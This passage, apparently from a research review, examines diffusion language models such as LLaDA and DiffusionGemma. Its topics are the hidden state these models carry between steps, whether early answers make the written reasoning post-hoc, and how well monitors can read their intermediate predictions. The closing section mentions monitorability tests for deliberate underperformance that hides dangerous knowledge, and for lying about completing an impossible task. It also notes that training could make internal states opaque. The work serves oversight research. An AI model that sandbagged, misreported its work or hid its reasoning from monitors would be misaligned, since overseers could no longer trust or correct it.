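With the memory zeroed, LLaDA scored 15.9 points below the original network on GSM8K. Xia and colleagues suggest that LLaDA depends on the memory to preserve information more than Dream does. But the original LLaDA scored 78.5% with no memory, so most of the drop must come from the added modules disrupting the network when they have no stored state to read.

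On Dream, the version with a zeroed memory kept about four-fifths of the improvement over the original network, averaged over these two tests and two others. Most of the gain therefore didn't depend on carrying anything from one step to the next. The new modules may have helped simply by adjusting the network's input.

### What DiffusionGemma carries

According to Google's *Diffusion in Text Generation Explained*, its text diffusion model DiffusionGemma starts with a "canvas" of 256 random tokens and can revise any of them at any step. A token that looks settled may therefore change later, whereas a standard masked diffusion model keeps the tokens it has committed. Because DiffusionGemma has no masked cells, applying the NLL probe to it would mean scoring positions whose tokens can still change.

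At each step the model passes on the canvas and a matrix $S^t$, which Engels and colleagues define as

$$S^t=\mathrm{softmax}(\ell^t/\tau_t)\,W_E$$

The softmax turns the token scores $\ell^t$ into probabilities, $\tau_t$ is a temperature that falls from 0.8 to 0.4 over the run, and $W_E$ holds one vector for each token. If a position has probability 0.6 on "3" and 0.4 on "4", it passes on a mixture of their vectors in those proportions. The next step puts the mixture through a small network and adds the result to the vector for the token currently on the canvas.

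Because of this matrix, the model's opaque serial depth depends on whether the states between steps count as readable. It is 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma model if they don't, and 1.1 times if they do. The larger ratio assumes the maximum of 48 steps. DiffusionGemma normally stops after 12 to 16, which would lower the ratio to about ten.

#### Keeping only the likeliest tokens

To test whether the carried distributions contain anything beyond readable guesses, Engels and colleagues kept only the most likely tokens at each position, with their original probabilities, and spread the remaining probability evenly over the rest of the vocabulary. Keeping either the top eight tokens per position or every token with a probability above 0.03 was enough to match the unmodified model on tests of programming, mathematics and science.

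They then checked what those tokens were. With the 0.03 cutoff, more than 85% of them matched or resembled the final token at the same or a nearby position, even in the first steps. With eight tokens per position, many more were unrelated to the final text, especially late in the run, when the model is often nearly certain of one token and the other seven are mostly noise. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their case for readability is "not airtight", since a token that looks like an ordinary guess could serve another purpose.

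Harsher cuts did reduce performance, and there is some dispute about why. The lost probabilities might have contained information the model needed. Engels and colleagues warned that their procedure might overstate how much the model needed it, because the evenly spread remainder was unlike anything the model had seen in training. Researchers who later repeated the experiment found that the truncated model often got stuck repeating one token and never reached an answer. When they doubled the maximum number of steps to 96, raised the temperatures and made the sampler more cautious about accepting tokens, the model performed well even if they kept only the most likely token at each position.

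This makes it unlikely that DiffusionGemma needs to carry a lot of hidden information between steps to solve these problems. But the extra steps also gave the model more chances to recompute what the truncation had removed. The result shows that the model can do without the less likely tokens under gentler settings, but not how much it uses them in a normal run.

#### Changing the less likely tokens

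The follow-up experiments also altered the distribution directly. In one, the prompt asked DiffusionGemma to choose a letter and then write the letter three places later in the alphabet. Without intervention, it wrote G and J. Partway through a run, the researchers added probability to H at the first position but kept G as the most likely letter. One step later, the second position switched from J to K, which is three places after H.

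Whichever letter was injected, the strongest response was usually at the matching target. Injecting several letters at once raised the probabilities of all the matching targets together more often than chance would predict. The next step can therefore compute with alternatives that have not yet become the leading prediction.

The same approach showed no significant effect for multiplication or absolute value. A fixed shift may be unusually easy for the network. If it represents the alphabet as points on a circle, shifting by three letters is a single rotation, and applying that rotation to a mixture of letters gives the corresponding mixture of answers. Multiplication and absolute value don't have such an obvious shortcut. The null results don't rule out other uses of the distribution, but they give no reason to think that DiffusionGemma can run arbitrary calculations on several alternatives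 at once.

Injected probabilities show what the model can respond to, which may differ from what it does without them. A further experiment was meant to find a case where the model used a less likely alternative without injection. When asked for a palindrome made of whole words, DiffusionGemma first settled on "All leaves fall when leaves fall all." After a few steps it switched to "All for one and one for all." The probability of the second phrase had started near zero and grown while the canvas still showed the first.

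Deleting the second phrase's tokens from the distribution could prevent the switch, so that phrase's growing probability helped cause it. This is the more direct evidence of carry-over, but it comes from one prompt, and the researchers had searched for a task where the effect might appear. Deleting equally likely tokens that belong to neither phrase would show whether the switch is simply easy to disrupt.

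Engels and colleagues describe a case in which an intermediate token disappears from the final text. They asked the model for a sequence similar to the Fibonacci numbers, with any final digit 3 replaced by the word "Gold". In successful runs, the model often wrote the 3 first, filled in later terms that depended on it, and only then changed it to "Gold". But the 3 was readable on the canvas until it was replaced, so the canvas could have carried it forward without the matrix.

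### A test on the same board

The fixed-board comparison, which holds the visible tokens constant, suggests a cleaner experiment. It needs a Sudoku model with a carried state, such as Relay. A researcher would run the model on a puzzle until, say, 30 cells were still masked, filling cells with correct digits along the way. At that point they would save the board $B$ and the carried state $s$. They would then run one further step from the same board under three conditions: with the saved state intact, with the state set to zero, and with a state $s'$ saved from another puzzle. Scoring the same 30 cells each time gives two differences:

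$$\Delta_{\text{zero}}=\mathrm{NLL}(B,0)-\mathrm{NLL}(B,s),\qquad \Delta_{\text{swap}}=\mathrm{NLL}(B,s')-\mathrm{NLL}(B,s)$$

A positive value means that the model predicts the masked cells better with its own state.

| $\Delta_{\text{zero}}$ | $\Delta_{\text{swap}}$ | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Near zero | Near zero | The model doesn't use the state at this step |
| Positive | Near zero | The model needs a state of the usual kind, but it can come from any puzzle |
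| Near zero | Positive | The model can work the digits out again from the board, but a wrong state misleads it |
| Positive | Positive | The model probably uses information specific to this puzzle |

In this setting, the saved state can't contain clues that the board lacks, because the sampler never removes a committed digit. If the correct state lowers the NLL, it does so by making existing information easier to use. This argument doesn't apply to DiffusionGemma, whose matrix may preserve a token that is no longer on the canvas.

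Both differences could still be positive when the network's own state helps little, if zeros disrupt the network and a foreign state misleads it. How much zeros disrupt it depends on training. Relay receives a zero state only at the start of a puzzle, whereas *Loopholing Discrete Diffusion* trains with zero states on texts at every level of masking. A fourth condition would help with Relay. The model would run once on the saved board with a zero state, and the resulting hidden states would be used as the carried state. They would fit the puzzle and resemble the states the network usually receives, but would contain no work from earlier steps. If the saved state gave a lower NLL than this fresh one, the earlier steps would have contributed something that a single extra pass could not replace.

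The other puzzle should have the same number of masked cells, since hidden states can contain information about how far a run has got. A relabelled copy of the original puzzle would be a closer match. For example, the copy could be the small board with 3 and 4 exchanged. If swapping in a state from that copy moves the prediction in the harder cell from 3 towards 4, the model is using information in the state that is specific to the copy. As with swaps at single cells, that information might be the finished answer or only the copy's clues.

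If the network can complete two rounds of deduction in one pass, a fresh state and one more pass should bring it to a solving depth of about 4 on the saved board. Stored work from earlier steps should therefore help most in deeper cells. An equal improvement at every depth would be more consistent with a general gain in confidence.

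## Does an early answer make the written reasoning an afterthought?

When a diffusion model's answer is readable while most of its reasoning is still masked, the reasoning may be an afterthought, written to justify an answer the model already has. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) defines such post-hoc reasoning as steps that rationalise a predetermined answer and do not reflect how the model decided. An early reading is not enough to establish this, because it is evidence only about when the answer became readable, and the definition concerns what caused the answer.

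Suppose a model has to work out how many pens there are in 3 boxes of 14. After a few steps it gives 42 a probability of 0.9 in the answer position, and the positions for its working are all still masked. The working may turn out to be an afterthought, but there are other explanations:

- The problem may be easy enough to solve in one run of the network. The model then doesn't need to write "3 × 14 = 42", but the equation may still describe what it computed.
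- The 42 may be a guess that the working could still overturn. If the working confirms it, the answer never changes, and the run looks just like one in which the working had no influence.
- The model may already predict the working in positions that the sampler has not filled. Masked positions can attend to one another, so those predictions may have helped to produce the 42.

Researchers try to separate these explanations by changing or removing the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes, but the results need careful interpretation. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five left-to-right models on four tasks with two possible answers. A linear probe on the hidden state just before the reasoning predicted the model's eventual answer with an AUC above 0.9 in most cases. The probe did worse on logical deduction (0.69 to 0.88),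 the task where written reasoning improved accuracy most.

Cox and colleagues then took 50 correct responses for each combination of model and task and replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis. In 18 of the 20 combinations, at most 20% of the answers changed. On one task, spotting anachronisms, more than half of every model's answers changed when the researchers instead inserted reasoning with a mistake that implied the opposite answer. The models could answer those questions without their reasoning, but they often followed misleading reasoning when it was there, so an early answer can still change.

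An unchanged answer doesn't show that the reasoning is misleading either. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that when models already strongly favoured an answer, they mostly gave that answer with or without reasoning. Their reasoning was more often unfaithful when their preference was weak.

### Asking for the answer first

A left-to-right model that has to state its answer first must choose it before writing any working, whereas a masked diffusion model can leave the answer masked at the top of the output while it fills in the explanation below. In *Thinking Out of Order*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this helps by asking LLaDA, Dream and the left-to-right model Qwen2.5-7B for the answer before or after the reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, asking for the answer first lowered accuracy by 2 percentage points for LLaDA,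 46 for Dream and 67 for Qwen. Dream's origins in a left-to-right model may explain why the order affected it much more than LLaDA.

Yu and colleagues also built ReasonOrderQA, a test of 1,000 problems in which a model must find three or four numbers in a long passage and put them into a formula. They varied the order in which LLaDA filled its output.

| Model and filling order | Reasoning requested first | Answer requested first |
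|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, most confident first | 69.0% | 57.3% |
| LLaDA, random | 60.1% | 51.1% |
| LLaDA, left to right | 64.0% | 47.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.8% | 29.4% |

When LLaDA filled an answer-first output from left to right, it committed the answer after 10 to 13 of its 256 steps, before writing any reasoning, and was still right 47.2% of the time. Letting it delay the answer until it was confident raised accuracy by another ten points. That delay does not explain the other 18 points of LLaDA's lead over Qwen. LLaDA may have used its predictions for the masked reasoning, or its training may have made it better at answering directly.

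The formulas came in four levels of difficulty. The table shows when LLaDA committed its answer with the most confident positions filled first. It also shows when LLaDA's predictions for the rest of the output first included nearly all the right numbers from the passage, whether or not the sampler had committed them.

| Formula | Average step when the answer is committed | Step when the right numbers are readable | Accuracy with the answer first |
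|---|---|---|---|
| X + Y + Z | 10.1 | 87 | over 95% |
| X + Y − Z | 12.8 | 49 | about 55% |
| (X + Y) × Z | 63.1 | 63 | about 35% |
| (X − Y × Z) × W | 203.1 | 20 | 1 of 109 |

LLaDA predicted the right numbers long before it committed an answer on the hardest formula, but on the two easiest it committed the answer long before it could list the numbers to be added. This layout places the list at the end, so on the easy formulas LLaDA may have computed the numbers before it could predict their positions, even though the list looks like an afterthought. When the output had 64 positions instead of 256, the right numbers were readable within 4 to 11 steps at every difficulty level. How early the reasoning seems to be available therefore depends partly on the length of the output.

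A late answer doesn't prove that the reasoning helped. LLaDA got only one of the 109 hardest problems right, and it committed that answer earlier than most of its wrong ones. It may have committed the others late only because its predictions for them were uncertain.

Yu and colleagues identify two conditions that weaken the advantage of delaying the answer. The first is an answer that is about as easy to predict as the steps leading to it. With X + Y − Z, there was little to make the sampler delay the answer, and accuracy barely improved after step 20. With (X + Y) × Z, accuracy rose from about 25% at step 20 to 35% by the end. The second is a long output. Accuracy was lower with 256 positions than with 64, possibly because the model had to compare the difficulty of many more positions at once.

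### When the verdict comes first anyway

In *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, Devasier (2026) tested LLaDA on fact-checking, giving it real-world claims with evidence and asking for a true-or-false verdict and a short justification. Here, by contrast, LLaDA settled the verdict within the first few steps, even when the prompt asked for the justification first. Devasier attributes this to the task being fairly easy.

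LLaDA's accuracy fell when the verdict had to stay masked until the model had filled in a given share of the justification. It was 86.2% with no delay, 79.2% when the share was half, and 71.9% when it was nine-tenths. LLaDA often predicted the right verdict early, then changed its prediction as the justification grew. The justification therefore influenced the verdict in these runs, but mostly made it less accurate.

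Devasier also fixed a wrong verdict in place and had LLaDA write the justification around it. According to a language model judge, 44% of the justifications contradicted that verdict and supported the right one. The other 56% defended the wrong verdict, usually with faulty logic or invented facts. LLaDA then predicted the verdict from these justifications, after any words that revealed it were masked. Its accuracy was 57.3%, compared with 97.1% with justifications written by people.

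LLaDA was right on 17.2% of the true claims and 73.4% of the false ones. Given its overall accuracy of 57.3%, this implies that about 71% of the claims were false. Answering "false" every time would therefore have scored about 71%, well above 57.3% and almost as high as LLaDA's score with the longest delay.

These experiments show that LLaDA's verdict can depend on a justification that is already visible. In ordinary runs, however, the verdict came before most of the justification. The justification may therefore have been an afterthought, even though the same text could have changed the verdict if it had come earlier. LLaDA might also have used its early predictions of the masked justification to reach its verdict, but these experiments did not test that.

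### Replacing the reasoning with random tokens

Researchers who repeated Engels and colleagues' truncation experiment on DiffusionGemma also tested how much the model's answers depend on its reasoning. They held the model's written reasoning for a problem fixed on the canvas while the model produced the answer again. They then replaced part of that reasoning with random tokens, held those fixed at every step, and counted how often the answer changed.

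The problems came from four groups: puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, counting, hard arithmetic, and calculations whose result the model then had to transform. Three language models rated each problem's difficulty after seeing only the problem and its correct answer. For each problem, the researchers also recorded the step after which DiffusionGemma's answer stopped changing, taking the median of five runs.

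All three measures rose together. On harder problems, the answer settled later and was more likely to change when random tokens replaced the reasoning. The researchers also tracked DiffusionGemma's entropy in one run per problem. Entropy fell first on the answer when the answer hardly depended on the reasoning, and first on the reasoning when the answer depended on it heavily.

We would expect this if DiffusionGemma answers easy problems directly and works through hard ones in writing. But differences in difficulty alone could produce the correlation between when the answer settles and how much it depends on the reasoning, just as they can make a probe look accurate. Comparing several runs of the same problem would help show whether the answer depends less on the reasoning when it settles early.

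The random tokens also make the result hard to interpret. Every DiffusionGemma run starts from random tokens, but they normally disappear as the run continues. Any disturbance may change a low-confidence answer, whether or not the model had used the reasoning. An answer that stays the same is also ambiguous, because the model may have used its reasoning the first time and solved the problem directly the second time.

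A more specific test would change one number in the reasoning and keep the rest coherent. If the working for the pens were changed to "3 × 15 = 45" and the answer became 45, the model would be following the reasoning, not just reacting to damaged text. This would still only show how the model uses finished reasoning, which may differ from how it uses reasoning that is still being generated.

### The order in which DiffusionGemma accepts tokens

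In *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential*, Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) examined which parts of an output a model settles first, using 600 DiffusionGemma outputs (six tasks, 20 prompts per task and five runs per prompt). Because DiffusionGemma can revise any token, they recorded when its sampler first accepted each one and computed the rank correlation between that time and the token's position in the text. A correlation of 1 means the sampler first accepted tokens strictly from left to right, and 0 means there was no consistent direction.

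| Task | Order correlation | Average tokens accepted at once | Pairs of tokens accepted together |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 0.51 | 25.5 | 28% |
| Completing code | 0.43 | 23.0 | 49% |
| Writing code from a description | 0.60 | 19.8 | 19% |
| Short factual answers | 0.46 | 5.8 | 50% |
| Open-ended instructions | 0.50 | 12.6 | 11% |
| Structured data in JSON | −0.04 | 8.5 | 72% |

DiffusionGemma tends to work from left to right on everything except JSON, but only loosely. Accepting text from left to right in strict blocks of 16 tokens would have given a correlation of 0.94 to 0.96 on the mathematics, coding and open-ended tasks.

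This order is only a rough guide to whether the reasoning was an afterthought. At 25.5 tokens per batch, the sampler would accept a 100-token solution in about four batches, so the answer and the last lines of working could easily arrive together. The sampler also withdrew accepted tokens 4,524 times, and only 220 of the 600 outputs had no withdrawals. Asaria and colleagues warn that even a high correlation would not prove that the model reasons from left to right.

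The order in which cells are filled depends on the sampler as well as the network. *Scheduling Thoughts* left a Sudoku model unchanged and trained only a small module to choose the next cell. The share of puzzles solved rose from 82.0% with the best standard rule to 91.8% with the trained module.

### What a monitor could gain

A monitor is a person or another model that checks a model's output for signs of misbehaviour or faulty reasoning. Reading the answer positions during generation can give a monitor information that the finished text lacks. Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, with the answer first and the reasoning after it. At step 4 the model's leading answer was 9. Over the next three steps it filled in the reasoning and changed the answer to the correct one, 8. These intermediate predictions suggest that the reasoning corrected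 the answer, although it looks like a justification in the finished text, where the 8 comes first.

Sometimes DiffusionGemma settles on an answer early, and later reasoning fails to change it. A monitor could flag an answer that settled before the reasoning and conflicts with it. It could also flag answers that settle in a single step and then receive a long explanation, since Engels and colleagues think these probably come from shallower heuristics. Such a flag would be a reason to test the reasoning, but it wouldn't be evidence of deception, because easy problems produce the same pattern.

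The model's certainty may also help a monitor find mistakes on some tasks. In Asaria and colleagues' mathematics runs, lower entropy when the sampler accepted the tokens predicted a correct answer with an AUROC of 0.749 (95% interval 0.602 to 0.879). On factual questions the AUROC was 0.471, no better than chance. The mathematics result pools 20 problems, so entropy may mainly have distinguished easy problems from hard ones.

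It is still unclear whether monitors do better when given intermediate predictions. Supplying them would also take a lot of compute, because the monitor would have to process predictions from every denoising step as well as the final text.

Engels and colleagues tested how well a monitor could judge DiffusionGemma from its finished output, including its written reasoning. They compared it with Gemma 4, the left-to-right model that Google adapted to make it, on a public set of monitorability tests. Some of these tests add a hint to a question and check whether the monitor can tell when the hint affected the model's answer. Others use problems that require a particular theorem and check whether the monitor can find the theorem in the reasoning. The two models had similar scores.

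The comparison covers only six of the 12 datasets. On five of the others, including one on deliberately answering badly to hide dangerous knowledge, at least one model responded too little to the change in the prompt to allow a comparison. On the last, which checks whether a model lies about completing an impossible task, DiffusionGemma never misbehaved. The similar scores are therefore weak evidence of how easily a monitor could catch deliberate deception.

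DiffusionGemma also wrote less reasoning than Gemma 4 on every test. Longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor, so if the difference in length had any effect, it probably lowered DiffusionGemma's scores.

The length of the outputs matters more to whether the reasoning is an afterthought. DiffusionGemma writes in canvases of 256 tokens and finishes each one before starting the next, and the outputs in these tests spanned many canvases. Most of the reasoning was therefore probably finished before the model began the canvas with its answer, much as in a left-to-right model. An answer can settle before its reasoning only when both are on the same canvas, and Engels and colleagues did not test monitorability in that setting. Future models with larger canvases could do much more of their reasoning on the same canvas as the answer.

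Training may also change the result. DiffusionGemma inherited much of its behaviour from Gemma 4, and its design keeps the information it carries between steps close to ordinary tokens. Engels and colleagues warn that a different design, or a lot of reinforcement learning that rewards only the final result, could make a model's intermediate states much harder to read. They also write in *How transparent is DiffusionGemma and why it matters* that a left-to-right model's reasoning is easier to reconstruct than DiffusionGemma's. DiffusionGemma's predictions at each step are mostly readable, but any token on the canvas may have influenced any other, so it is hard to tell which ones led to the answer.
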